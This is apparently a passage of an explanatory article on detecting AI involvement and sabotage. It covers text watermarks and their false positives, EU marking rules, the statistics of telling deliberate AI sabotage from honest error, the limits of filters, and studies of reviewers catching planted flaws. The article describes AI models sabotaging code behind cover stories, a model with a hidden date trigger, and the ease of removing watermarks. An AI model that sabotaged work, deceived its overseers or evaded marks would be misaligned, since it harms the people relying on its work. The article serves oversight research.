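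Rijo reports that in OpenAI's own tests, at a target false positive rate of 1%, the company's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. OpenAI said that detection rates were "substantially lower" for content that allows less choice of words, such as mathematics.

### Watermarks that keep the model's probabilities

A green list makes some words likelier than the model intended. The Gumbel-max watermark, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed, avoids this. The key assigns every token a number u between 0 and 1 that looks random, and the software picks the token with the highest value of

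log(u) / p

where p is the token's probability. Averaged over all possible keys, each token still appears with probability p. If "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50%, the software picks whichever has the higher number. The numbers of a person's words average 1/2, while the higher of two random numbers averages 2/3, and the detector looks for that difference.

To someone without the key, watermarked text has the same distribution as unwatermarked text, so the watermark doesn't improve an ordinary text detector. The key holder can instead test whether the words are related to the key. A person's words are unrelated to a key they have never seen, even if they write exactly like the AI. A watermark therefore solves, in principle, the problem that Garland identified for students whose style is close to AI text, but the protection is weaker in practice because developers reuse the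 same key.

### False positives when everyone faces the same key

The usual guarantee on a watermark's false positive rate is an average over all possible keys, so an individual key's rate can be much higher. In an example from Dao and colleagues, 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, which makes the average false positive rate 1%. A developer who draws one of the bad keys will wrongly flag 10% of human text for as long as the key is in use.

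Bad keys can arise because some word pairs are very common. If a green-list key happens to make the words that usually follow "the" green, human passages will contain too many green tokens. The detector could repeatedly flag a writer who often uses those pairs, so flags on separate essays by that person would not be independent evidence.

Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys for each of several watermarks, with thresholds meant to give a false positive rate of 1%. For the green-list design, around 10% of keys had a false positive rate above 1.5% on a collection of web text. Their reconstruction of textGrain had an average rate of 1%, but 4.5% of keys exceeded 1.5% on the collection where it did worst.

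Dao and colleagues found a larger problem with SynthID-Text. The detector they consider most likely to be in use has no theoretical threshold, so an operator has to set one by scoring a sample of unwatermarked text. When they set the threshold using web text and then tested unwatermarked Python code, the detector flagged more than a third of the code, averaged across keys. The companies' detectors are not public and may behave differently, but the test shows that a false positive rate measured on essays may be badly wrong for programs.

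For watermarks with a theoretical threshold, Dao and colleagues recommend a much stricter one. To keep the risk from both bad keys and bad luck below 1%, they would have the monitor flag only passages whose scores would occur by chance at most 0.0025% of the time. With this threshold, the green-list detector still caught 99.3% of fully watermarked 1,000-token passages, down from 99.8%. Detection would fall more for mixed documents. The threshold z-score rises from about 2.3 to 4.1, so the half-human passage that scored 2.8 would no longer be flagged.

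### Finding a watermark in a mixed document

Li, Ruan and colleagues designed tests for watermarked text that people have edited. They assume that the watermark survives at an unknown fraction ε of positions. A simple detector adds up the scores from all n tokens, but their tests for Gumbel-max check for an excess of extreme scores, much as higher criticism does. This helps because the model picks an unlikely word only when that word's pseudorandom number is very close to 1. A few surviving words of this kind can be stronger evidence than a slight rise in the average score.

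Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, compare the two approaches. Let Δ be the chance that the model picks something other than its likeliest token. In simplified form, reliable detection requires a large value of

- n × ε² × Δ, for Gumbel-max with the better tests
- n × ε² × Δ², for Gumbel-max with a simple sum, and for textGrain with any test

The result for textGrain assumes that certain settings stay fixed as the text gets longer. In a document of 10,000 tokens with Δ = 0.1, the first of these expressions reaches 1 when the watermark survives at about 3% of positions, and the second at about 10%. The theorems describe very long texts, so these percentages are only a rough guide. The theorems are consistent with OpenAI's statement that textGrain matched or outperformed the other watermarks it tested, because a design can do well on ordinary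 passages and worse on long, heavily diluted ones.

If the surviving AI text is all in one place, the monitor can search for it. Suppose a 1,000-token document contains one watermarked passage of 100 tokens, 70 of them green. Over the whole document, about 520 tokens are green and z is only 1.3. In the passage alone, z is 4. Only about one in 30,000 human passages would score that high, but a human document of that length contains 901 stretches of 100 tokens, so the chance of a false alarm is up to about 3%. A monitor that doesn't know the passage's length has to try more stretches and set a higher threshold.

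Li, Wen and colleagues describe several such methods, including exhaustive searches, faster searches by dynamic programming and change-point detection. The detector in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* works if the document contains any unbroken run of AI text that is unpredictable enough.

### Why a green list can't reveal the AI share

A university might allow essays with an AI share of 10% but not 50%. Even with the key, it couldn't reliably tell them apart by counting green tokens. The expected green fraction of a mixed document is

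(1 − ε)γ + εμ

where μ is the green fraction at positions where the watermark survives. The monitor knows γ but not μ, which depends on how predictable the AI's words were. If 60% of a document's tokens are green and γ is 50%, all of these explanations fit:

| Watermarked share (ε) | Green fraction where the watermark survives (μ) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 60% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 20% | 100% |

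The count shows only that the share is at least 20%. With more text, we could measure the 60% more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which row is correct. Li, Wen and colleagues prove that the share remains unidentifiable when μ varies from token to token, as it does in real text. Each token is either green or red, which is too little information to separate a few strongly watermarked words from many weakly watermarked ones.

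Gumbel-max gives each token a number instead of a colour, which makes it possible to estimate the watermarked share of a document. Watermarked tokens rarely have very low numbers, so nearly all the low numbers come from unwatermarked tokens. If 10% of unwatermarked tokens should have a number below 0.1 and only 6% of the document's tokens do, about 60% of the document is unwatermarked, and the watermarked share is about 40%.

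This simple estimate is slightly too low because a few watermarked words have low numbers. Suppose the true share is 40% and the AI always chose between two equally likely words. A cut-off of 0.1 would give an estimate of 36%, and a cut-off of 0.01 would give 39.6%. But in a document of 1,000 tokens, only about six would fall below the lower cut-off, so chance would affect the estimate much more. Li, Wen and colleagues developed better estimators that use all the numbers and correct for the watermarked words, using watermarked text from a similar open model. They prove that inverse-transform sampling, another design they studied, also allows the share to be estimated.

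Even a perfect estimate would measure how much of the watermark survives, which can differ from the share of the text that the AI wrote. If the watermark depends on the four preceding tokens and a person changes every tenth token, each change spoils the watermark at that token and the next four. The watermark then survives at only half of the positions, although the AI wrote 90% of the tokens. Words the AI had no choice about cause a similar error, because the numbers the watermark assigns to them look like those for human words.

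### What a detected watermark means

A watermark can show that a particular developer's model was probably involved, but it can't distinguish text the model wrote from text it heavily edited, as Anthropic acknowledges. A translation by Claude, Anthropic's AI system, carries a watermark because Claude chose every word, even if a person wrote the original.

The absence of a watermark is weaker evidence than its presence. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists several innocent reasons for a missing mark, including short passages, heavy editing and older models. A company's detector would also miss text from another company's AI, since each company has its own key. Theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, a determined person can remove any strong watermark without ruining the text. Aaronson writes in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that removing current ones takes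 only "a little extra work".

### Records of the writing process

Garland suggests that universities assess drafts or hold an oral defence instead of relying on the submitted text. Workplaces can keep similar evidence, but each kind leaves different things undetected.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | When each passage entered the document | Where the passage was before that |
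| Keystroke record | That someone typed the words instead of pasting them | Whether the typist composed the words or copied them |
| Signed provenance data | That the holder of a signing key vouched for a file, and that the signed content hasn't changed since | What happened before the signing, and where unsigned files came from |
| Label on an AI code change | That a tool or a programmer declared AI involvement | Which lines the AI wrote, and whether unlabelled changes are human |

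If 600 words appear in a version history all at once, somebody almost certainly pasted them. They could have come from a chatbot or from the writer's own notes. Suppose such a paste occurs in 60% of AI-written essays and 5% of human ones, a likelihood ratio of 12. If 10% of essays are AI-written, a paste raises the probability of AI authorship to about 57%, which is a reason to ask the writer for an explanation but not to assume guilt.

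A keystroke record rules out pasting, but a student can read a chatbot's answer on a phone and type it into the document. Copying may look different from composing, with fewer long pauses and less rewriting, but telling them apart is another statistical problem with its own false positives. Someone who types a clean copy of a handwritten draft will look like someone copying from an AI. A person who wants to mislead the monitor can also imitate the habits of composing.

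These records are better evidence that an AI was involved than that it wasn't. If a company stores everything its AI system produces, finding a long passage of a report word for word in those outputs is strong evidence that the passage went through the system. To prove that a person worked unaided, the record would also have to cover every other device and conversation available to that person.

Signed provenance data belongs to a file, while a text watermark stays in the words when someone copies them elsewhere. When Claude creates a supported type of file, such as a PNG image, it attaches a signed note in a standard format called C2PA. Forging the signature without the key is practically impossible, so it doesn't produce chance false positives the way a statistical test does. But Anthropic warns that converting, re-saving or screenshotting a file can remove the note.

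Labels are especially useful for code because watermarks in code are weak. A coding assistant can add a line naming itself as co-author to the message that accompanies each change. This works best when the assistant submits changes through a system that adds the label automatically. If a programmer copies code from a chatbot and submits it under their own name, the label will appear only if the programmer adds it. A label on a 50-line change also doesn't show that the AI wrote ten of the lines, or whether any of the lines are safe.

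### What EU law requires and who watermarks text

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The European Commission says the technical methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". The article exempts systems to the extent that they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied, so it doesn't require a mark on every document that AI helped produce.

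These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law gave providers whose systems were already on the EU market until 2 December, as Ball (2026) explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*. Content generated before 2 August needs no mark, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*.

The people and organizations that use these systems have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose the text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore publish an article co-written with AI without a visible label if an editor has checked it and the paper takes editorial responsibility for it.

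Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which about 190 organizations had signed by the end of July. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the code's drafters set the limit for "very short" text at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Many paragraphs in a mixed document are shorter than that.

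Google already watermarks most of its AI-generated text with SynthID, according to the Australian Computer Society (ACS). Anthropic applies its version worldwide. By early December 2026, it covered Claude Fable 5.2 and many older models, though some of the older ones may not carry the mark reliably if a user changes certain sampling settings.

OpenAI has taken a more limited approach. In October 2026 it let API customers, who build the company's models into their own products, turn on watermarking for some models. It also announced that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks, but not by default elsewhere. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, the company calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

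Few people can check for these marks. OpenAI restricts its detector to approved researchers and expert organizations. Anthropic offers its own to eligible groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational organizations, and to some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reports that Aaronson welcomed the law but was "disappointed" that the public still lacked effective detection tools. A monitor that doesn't know which AI system a writer used would need access to every developer's detector, and would still miss text from models that don't add a watermark.

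## Can sabotage be told apart from an honest mistake?

Suppose a company's payroll program rounds every overtime shift down to a whole hour, and the version history shows that an AI coding assistant wrote the line that does the rounding. Whether the line is wrong depends on the employment contract, which might allow rounding down. If the contract promises pay by the minute, the line is wrong, but it would look the same whether the AI misread its instructions or underpaid the staff on purpose.

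People can use an output monitor to investigate where a passage came from, whether it is flawed, and whether anyone intended the flaw. Knowing who or what wrote the passage does not settle the other two questions, because AI systems write plenty of correct code, and people make mistakes and commit fraud without AI.

The company can also fix the flaw without knowing whether it was deliberate. A clerk who compares one payslip with the contract can find the error, and a programmer can correct it in minutes. After an honest mistake, the company might then add a test for overtime pay, but after sabotage it would need to recheck everything else the AI system had written and would probably stop using it.

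### What one flaw shows about intent

The honest error rate is how often a well-meaning author makes a certain kind of flaw. If a flaw appears in one in 10,000 programs by honest authors and one in 100 programs by saboteurs, finding it multiplies the odds of sabotage by 100. But if only one AI system in 10,000 is a saboteur, the probability of sabotage is still only about 1%.

A common kind of flaw is much weaker evidence. Suppose an honest AI makes a certain kind of flaw in 5% of its programs, and a sabotaging AI plants the same kind in enough others to raise the rate to 6%. A flawed program then has a likelihood ratio of 0.06/0.05, or 1.2, in favour of sabotage, which is almost no evidence. If planted flaws look just like honest ones, so that the total variation distance between the two kinds is zero, studying the flaw more closely adds nothing. Only an excess of flaws across many programs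 can then reveal the sabotage.

The number of programs needed follows from the same reasoning as the earlier dilution formula. Let the monitor accept a 5% false positive rate and want 90% power:

1. In n programs, an honest AI makes 0.05n flaws on average, with a standard deviation of 0.218√n.
2. For a 5% false positive rate, the alarm threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations above that average.
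3. A sabotaging AI produces 0.06n flaws on average, with a standard deviation of 0.237√n. For 90% power, that average has to be 1.28 standard deviations above the threshold.
4. The gap between the two averages, 0.01n, must therefore equal (1.645 × 0.218 + 1.28 × 0.237)√n, or about 0.663√n. This gives n ≈ 4,400.

An honest AI would introduce about 220 flaws in 4,400 programs, and the monitor raises an alarm at 244 flaws. The sabotaging AI would introduce about 264, of which about 44 are deliberate. Even after a correct alarm, the monitor can't identify the deliberate flaws, because each flaw has a one in six chance of being deliberate.

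| Honest error rate | Extra flaws from sabotage | Programs to check | Deliberate flaws by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points | 1,200 | 24 |
| 5% | 1 point | 4,400 | 44 |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 17,000 | 85 |
| 0.5% | 1 point | 800 | 8 |

A saboteur who acts half as often can do about twice as much total damage before being detected. Reducing honest mistakes also makes sabotage easier to detect, because deliberate errors stand out more when there are fewer honest ones.

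A monitor that updates its evidence after every program, instead of waiting for a fixed total, could detect the one-point excess with fewer programs. The standard test of this kind would need about 2,400 on average. All these figures hold only if reviewers find every flaw. If they find only half of the flaws of each kind, the fixed-size test needs about 9,000 programs, and the AI will have planted about 90 flaws by then.

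### Innocent reasons for an excess

The calculation also assumes that the monitor knows the exact honest error rate. If it has to estimate the rate from a trusted author's work, it needs about 8,900 programs from each author. Both sets of programs also have to be equally difficult, since harder tasks could easily raise an honest error rate from 5% to 6%.

Suspicion alone can make an AI seem to write flawed programs more often than other programmers do. Suppose 10% of programs contain a flaw, whoever wrote them, and reviewers normally find half of the flawed ones. If reviewers look harder at the AI's work and find 60%, they will record flaws in 6% of its programs and 5% of everyone else's.

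Courts have faced a similar problem when many patients died or collapsed during one nurse's shifts. In an ordinary murder case, investigators know that somebody killed the victim and have to find out who. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) points out that in these cases it is also uncertain whether anyone was killed. The Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk was suspected of murder in 2001 and sentenced to life in prison, but was declared innocent in 2010 (Gill, Fenton and colleagues, *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases*, 2021). Richard Gill, a statistician who worked on both papers, warns in Leiden University's *‘In a normal murder case, you actually have a body’* (2023) that investigators who start from a suspicious cluster may assume there was a murderer and then favour evidence that fits.

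Counting bad outcomes is still worthwhile. The Royal Statistical Society's *Dealing with uncertainty in medical murder cases* (2022) discusses Harold Shipman, a British doctor convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients. Statisticians argued that better monitoring of patient outcomes could have saved some of his victims. An excess of bad outcomes is a good reason to investigate, but evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as a record of the AI's instructions and actions.

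### When one flaw is enough

Counting flaws can't prevent a disaster if a single flaw is enough to cause one. In the main example, the AI plants its first flaw after about 100 programs on average, but the fixed-size test needs 4,400 programs, which would contain about 44 planted flaws. If reviewers have a 90% chance of catching each one, they have only about a 1% chance of catching all 44.

A clean record gives limited reassurance too. By the same 3/n calculation as for a detector's false positives, reviewers would have to check three million random items and find no disastrous flaws to show that such flaws occur in fewer than one item in a million. This assumes that reviewers never miss such a flaw and that the AI will behave the same way in future. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, a problem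 that no amount of sampling before then would reveal.

Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety theory group, and favours examining a model's internal workings over relying on samples of its behaviour. According to the center's *Competing with sampling*, the group reorganized its research in 2025 around understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can. Such methods need access to the model, which an output monitor doesn't have. The monitor's best option is to check every item for disastrous flaws and block them, whether or not anyone intended them.

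### Limits on automatic filters

Theorists have also asked whether an automatic filter could always recognize harmful work, regardless of intent. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that in some cases it could not. One of their results, on filters that screen a user's prompts, applies only if the filter runs much faster than the model it protects. Their result on output filters is stronger because it also covers filters with more computing power than the model.

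Both results assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to set but take a long, predictable time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The usual candidate is to square a number again and again, each time keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but everyone else seems to have to do every squaring in turn, although nobody has proved this.

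Given that assumption, Ball and colleagues prove that for any language model whose outputs are varied enough, there is another model, about equally fast, whose outputs are harmful by some measure but which no efficient filter can tell from the first model's. "Efficient" here excludes computations long enough to break the cryptography. A filter could still block the harmful outputs by blocking everything, including the harmless ones.

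Quanta Magazine's headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is broader than the theorem. Ball and colleagues prove that a troublesome model and harm measure exist by building both for the purpose. In their construction, whether an output is harmful depends on the solution to a puzzle that the filter cannot solve in time, whereas the harm in the payroll program depends on what it pays people, which anyone can calculate. The new harm measure also agrees with the original one on almost all of the first model's outputs, so the proof doesn't suggest that filters fail on ordinary work. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize.

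Ball and colleagues answer the charge that their theorem is artificial with examples from computer security, where weaknesses that once looked contrived have later caused real losses. In 2016, an attacker used one to steal over $60 million through Ethereum, a blockchain platform. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) discusses a similar objection to related theorems, that "SGD is not a cryptographer". Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train neural networks, seems unlikely to invent advanced cryptography by accident. The paper responds with the hypothesis that ordinary safety training could act as the adversary. The objection is weaker for sabotage, since a saboteur is an adversary by definition. But Ball and colleagues' theorem still doesn't show that any existing AI system could build such a case, or that the harms people worry about have this form.

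### No checker can clear every safe program

Some limits on checking programs hold without any cryptographic assumption. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a gatekeeper who must decide from a program's code whether it will ever perform a forbidden operation. Consider a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation only if it finds one. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which no one has proved or disproved.

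The general proof uses the same idea. It takes any computation and adds the forbidden operation at the end, so the resulting program is safe exactly when the computation never finishes. A procedure that could eventually confirm the safety of every safe program could therefore also identify every computation that never finishes. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no procedure can do this. However, running a dangerous program for long enough will always expose it.

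A time limit lets the gatekeeper answer the question by running the program for the full time and watching what it does. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program.

Ordinary programs may be far easier to judge than these worst cases. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test 2.9%, and a 32-step test 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. The programs were random sequences of simple instructions, so these rates don't carry over to software written by people or AI systems, but they show how rare the difficult cases can be.

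Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, reach a similar conclusion about rules for AI outputs in general. If a system can produce any text, a perfect filter exists only for rules that an algorithm can always decide. For other rules, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. Those mistakes could all be on outputs that almost never occur, so the theorem sets no minimum on a filter's average error.

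A filter's low average error is less reassuring when someone is trying to get past it. Suppose one use in 1,000 comes from a saboteur, 1% of the saboteur's attempts succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected loss is 0.001 × 0.01 × $10 million, or $100 per use, even if the filter makes almost no mistakes on everyone else's work.

### An experiment with bounded filters

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested whether a filter could eliminate harmful answers if it had more answers to choose from. They gave language models prompts designed to draw out harmful content, had a filter choose the safest-looking of up to 64 answers, and measured how often the chosen answer was harmful. The test involves misuse by a user rather than sabotage by the AI, but the filter's job is similar.

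| Model | 1 answer | Up to 16 answers | Up to 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

The harmful rate fell and then levelled off at what Dutt and colleagues call a "harm floor". They link it to a theoretical argument that safety training makes harmful answers rarer without removing them, so a filter with a limited number of tries will sometimes let one through. The paper only sketches the proofs, and one part of the argument assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The argument also requires the filter to pass on one of the model's answers, since a filter that could withhold them all would have a harmful rate of zero.

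The theory probably doesn't explain the size of the floor. If each answer had an independent 42% chance of being harmful, all 16 answers would be harmful for only about one in a million prompts, so a filter that could detect harm would almost always find a safe one. The remaining 28% must have another cause. Some prompts may nearly always draw harmful answers, or the filter may fail to detect harm, which is plausible because it scored answers by keywords. Dutt and colleagues also used a keyword rule to decide which answers were harmful, and they acknowledge that their measured floors are not definitive lower bounds.

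### Can good and bad causes always be told apart?

A program may pass a test because it works, or because the test misses what is wrong with it. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* asks, more generally, whether there is always an efficient way to tell which of two really different causes produced the same result. Its main example is an AI that plans actions by predicting what sensors will show. The sensors could show happy people because people are happy, or because somebody tampered with the sensors.

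The closest thing to a counterexample comes from tests for prime numbers. The Fermat test for a whole number n works as follows:

1. Pick a random whole number a smaller than n.
2. Calculate the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n.
3. Pass n if the remainder is a.

Every prime passes. For n = 7 and a = 3, 3⁷ is 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Most other numbers soon fail. For n = 15 and a = 2, the remainder is 8, not 2. But a few numbers that are not prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because its prime factors are all different, and subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 561 − 1 = 560.

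Primes and Carmichael numbers therefore pass for different reasons. Repeating the test doesn't separate them, but the stronger Rabin–Miller test does. When n is an odd prime, 1 and n − 1 are the only positive numbers below n whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. The Rabin–Miller test checks for others. For 561 it can find 67, because 67² is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1. This proves that 561 is not prime without finding its factors.

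The post's author knows of no case where two clearly different causes produce the same result and no efficient method can tell them apart. This is only weak evidence that such a method always exists, because nobody has defined "different causes" precisely enough to search properly for exceptions. Even where a good test exists, it may be much harder to find than a flawed one. Mathematicians used the Fermat test long before they found stronger ones. The author guesses there is about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

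The Alignment Research Center hopes to separate causes by looking inside the AI system that makes the predictions. Even if this works, it may not help a monitor that sees only the system's outputs, because that monitor has less information. If no general method can tell sound work from work that only passes its tests, the monitor could not rely on one either.

### Checking can be easier than producing

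The main reply to these results is that a monitor can require evidence that the work is correct and reject anything without it, so it may not need to recognize every harmful output. Checking such evidence is often much easier than producing it, as in the earlier example of a large number and its prime factors. The check gives the same result whether a person, an honest AI or a saboteur supplied the factors.

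In a method called proof-carrying code, each program arrives with a proof that it obeys a safety rule. The gatekeeper runs a simple program that checks the proof. Pérez-Acle's theorem still applies, so some safe programs will never have a proof that the checker accepts, and the gatekeeper rejects them along with the dangerous ones. That may be acceptable if programmers can rewrite rejected code in a form that is easier to prove safe. Similarly, a widely used tool called the eBPF verifier admits small programs into an operating system's core only if it can prove them safe.

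Tests show how a program behaves on the inputs somebody tried. If 10,000 random inputs all give correct results, the failure rate on inputs of that kind is probably below 0.03%, but a program that runs a million times a day could still fail almost 300 times a day. Trying every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years.

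Replication means having someone else redo the work, for example by writing a new analysis of the same data without seeing the original code. If two independent analysts are each wrong 5% of the time, both are wrong 0.25% of the time, and even then they may not reach the same wrong answer. Two copies of one AI model are unlikely to be independent. If a shared misunderstanding causes both copies to fail on the same 2% of tasks, comparing their answers may never reveal the error. A disagreement shows that at least one analysis is wrong, or that the method allows more than one answer, but it doesn't show whether anyone intended the difference.

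A formal proof can cover every input. Software engineers write a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do, and then prove that the program meets it. Amer and colleagues cite a verified operating-system kernel as an example. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorems, which rule out a single procedure that judges all programs correctly but allow proofs about particular ones. An AI can write both the program and the proof, because the proof checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote them. People relying on the proof still have to trust the checker and the assumptions about how the computer works.

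Some rules are easier to enforce while a program is running. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly if the forbidden actions are on a definite list and the monitor can observe and block every action. For example, a bank doesn't have to predict whether a program will ever attempt a payment above $10,000 if its payment system refuses all such payments. But this involves controlling the program's actions, which goes beyond judging finished work.

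### What the specification leaves out

A proof only shows that a program meets its specification, so any harm that the specification permits can remain. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the items in the input. Similarly, the payroll program could underpay everyone and still meet a specification that only forbids paying anyone more than the contract allows.

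Pérez-Acle acknowledges gaps of this kind in the paper's own definitions. The rule that a program must eventually answer every request sets no deadline or standard for the answer. The confidentiality rule compares what a program publishes but not how long it takes, so a proof that a program follows the rule would not cover anything the program's timing reveals.

Better wording can make a rule easier to check. Pérez-Acle recommends requirements such as publishing a signed statement before acting, because a finite record can show that a program did something at the right time but not that it will never do something. A monitor can confirm that the statement appeared, but somebody still has to decide whether its contents are true and whether the action was wise.

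Strict rules can also do harm. Amer and colleagues point out that a filter that blocks anything doubtful may also block a warning or remedy people need. For example, a rule against unproven changes to hospital software could delay an urgent repair.

Reports and other prose rarely have a complete specification. A reviewer can check a report's sums, quotations and citations, but can't prove that its emphasis is fair or that it leaves out nothing important. Ball and colleagues give the example of an AI-written business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude clients with certain characteristics. Every figure in the plan could be correct. To find the harm, a reviewer would have to work out who loses under the plan and judge whether that is acceptable, which may be as hard as writing a good plan.

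## How often do reviewers catch flaws planted in shared work?

Nobody knows how many flaws reviewers miss in ordinary work, because nobody has a complete list of them. Researchers therefore plant flaws and measure the fraction that reviewers find. This catch rate, also called the reviewers' power, means little without a false positive rate, which is how often they reject harmless work, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every flaw. Several of the tests below did not measure the false positive rate.

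### Developers working beside an AI

In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), over 100 developers each worked with one of four AI models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro) on a programming task that took about five hours and resembled ordinary development. The models sabotaged the work, and 94% of the developers failed to detect it. Sabotage succeeded less often when a safety monitor warned the developers, but 56% of the warned developers still accepted the malicious code.

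Drawing on participants' feedback, the researchers attribute the failures to very little code review, a plausible cover story from the AI, and too much trust in the AI. If developers hardly read the code, the 94% mostly measures whether they looked, and they might do much better if they had to read every change. But people's explanations of their own mistakes aren't always right, and trust in the AI is an easy explanation to give afterwards.

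A monitor's warnings help only if people act on them. If a monitor detects 90% of sabotage and developers act on 44% of its warnings, together they stop about 40%. Ignoring a warning was a mistake in this experiment but may be sensible elsewhere. If sabotage is as rare as one program in 10,000, as in the earlier example, nearly all warnings are false alarms, and developers would soon learn to dismiss them. A company could instead block each flagged change until a second person clears it, though this would delay work.

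The experimental setting could exaggerate the problem, because participants don't have to maintain the code or answer for the damage, and many companies have a second reviewer and further tests before release. But a developer who has used an assistant for months without trouble has even less reason to expect sabotage than someone in a study. With 94 misses among 100 people, the long-run rate would be between about 87% and 98%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the high miss rate. The exact figure probably doesn't apply to any particular workplace, but developers who review as little as these did are unlikely to catch much sabotage anywhere.

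In *The End of Code Review*, a position paper without new data, Monperrus (2026) argues that human reviewers end up approving AI-written code without properly checking it, because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. Monperrus proposes that AI agents review routine changes and people review the risky ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well the agents review.

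### Auditors looking for sabotage in research code

People do better when their job is to look for sabotage, though still not well. A 2026 benchmark tested this with nine machine-learning research projects. Each had an honest version of the code, which reproduced a main finding, and one or two sabotaged versions, which changed that finding. Auditors received a paper and one version of its code, with a 50% chance that it was sabotaged. They estimated the probability of sabotage and proposed five fixes in ranked order.

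| Auditor | AUROC | Correct fix ranked first | Correct fix in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best AI auditor | 0.77 | 42% | 53% |
| People with AI help | 0.68 | 38% | 54% |

The human reviewers had two hours per project and started with an audit by GPT-5.2. They reported relying heavily on AI to understand the code, so the second row doesn't show how well people do without AI. With only nine projects, the small differences between the rows could easily be due to chance.

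An AUROC of 0.77 is further from useful than it may sound. If the auditors' probabilities followed bell curves of equal width, the auditors would catch about 10% of sabotaged projects while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

A correct fix shows that the auditor found the flaw, while the probability of sabotage shows whether the auditor thought someone had planted it. Claude Opus 4.6 usually put that probability below 50%, even when it had proposed the correct fix. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors usually put it above 50%, partly because honest research code also contains bugs and odd choices that look suspicious. According to one of the benchmark's creators, deciding whether something suspicious was intentional or an honest mistake was often harder than finding it. This fits the earlier argument that a single flaw is weak evidence of intent. A research team that only wants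 correct results could use the fix without deciding whether the flaw was intentional.

The human auditors' AUROC was also lower because they used the probability scale differently. If one auditor gives honest projects a 70% chance of sabotage and another gives sabotaged projects 60%, the pooled ranking is wrong, even though each auditor may rank projects sensibly.

### Errors planted in scientific papers

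Journals were planting errors to test reviewers long before language models. In a study of reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*, researchers added nine major errors to each of three papers, and more than 400 people reviewed each one. They found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* also describes a test with nine errors, in which nearly a quarter of reviewers found one or none. In a 1998 study with eight errors, no reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*.

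These catch rates may understate how useful the reviewers were. A reviewer who finds two fatal errors can recommend rejection and has little reason to search for the other seven. But if the journal publishes the paper after the authors correct those two, the other errors stay in it.

AI reviewers vary widely in how many errors they catch. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers. Two open models tuned for reviewing machine-learning papers caught less than 3% of the errors in either field. On the astrophysics papers, a reviewing agent from Stanford caught 41%, and the best system caught about 71%.

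*ProReviewer* (2026) also tested several systems on single errors in 115 papers, and the best system caught only 27%. An error counted as caught only if the review listed it among the paper's weaknesses. Some reviewers recorded the error in their working notes but left it out of the review, so part of the failure was in reporting, not detection. The best system used a small model, and a larger one might have found more.

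### AI reviewers against AI attackers

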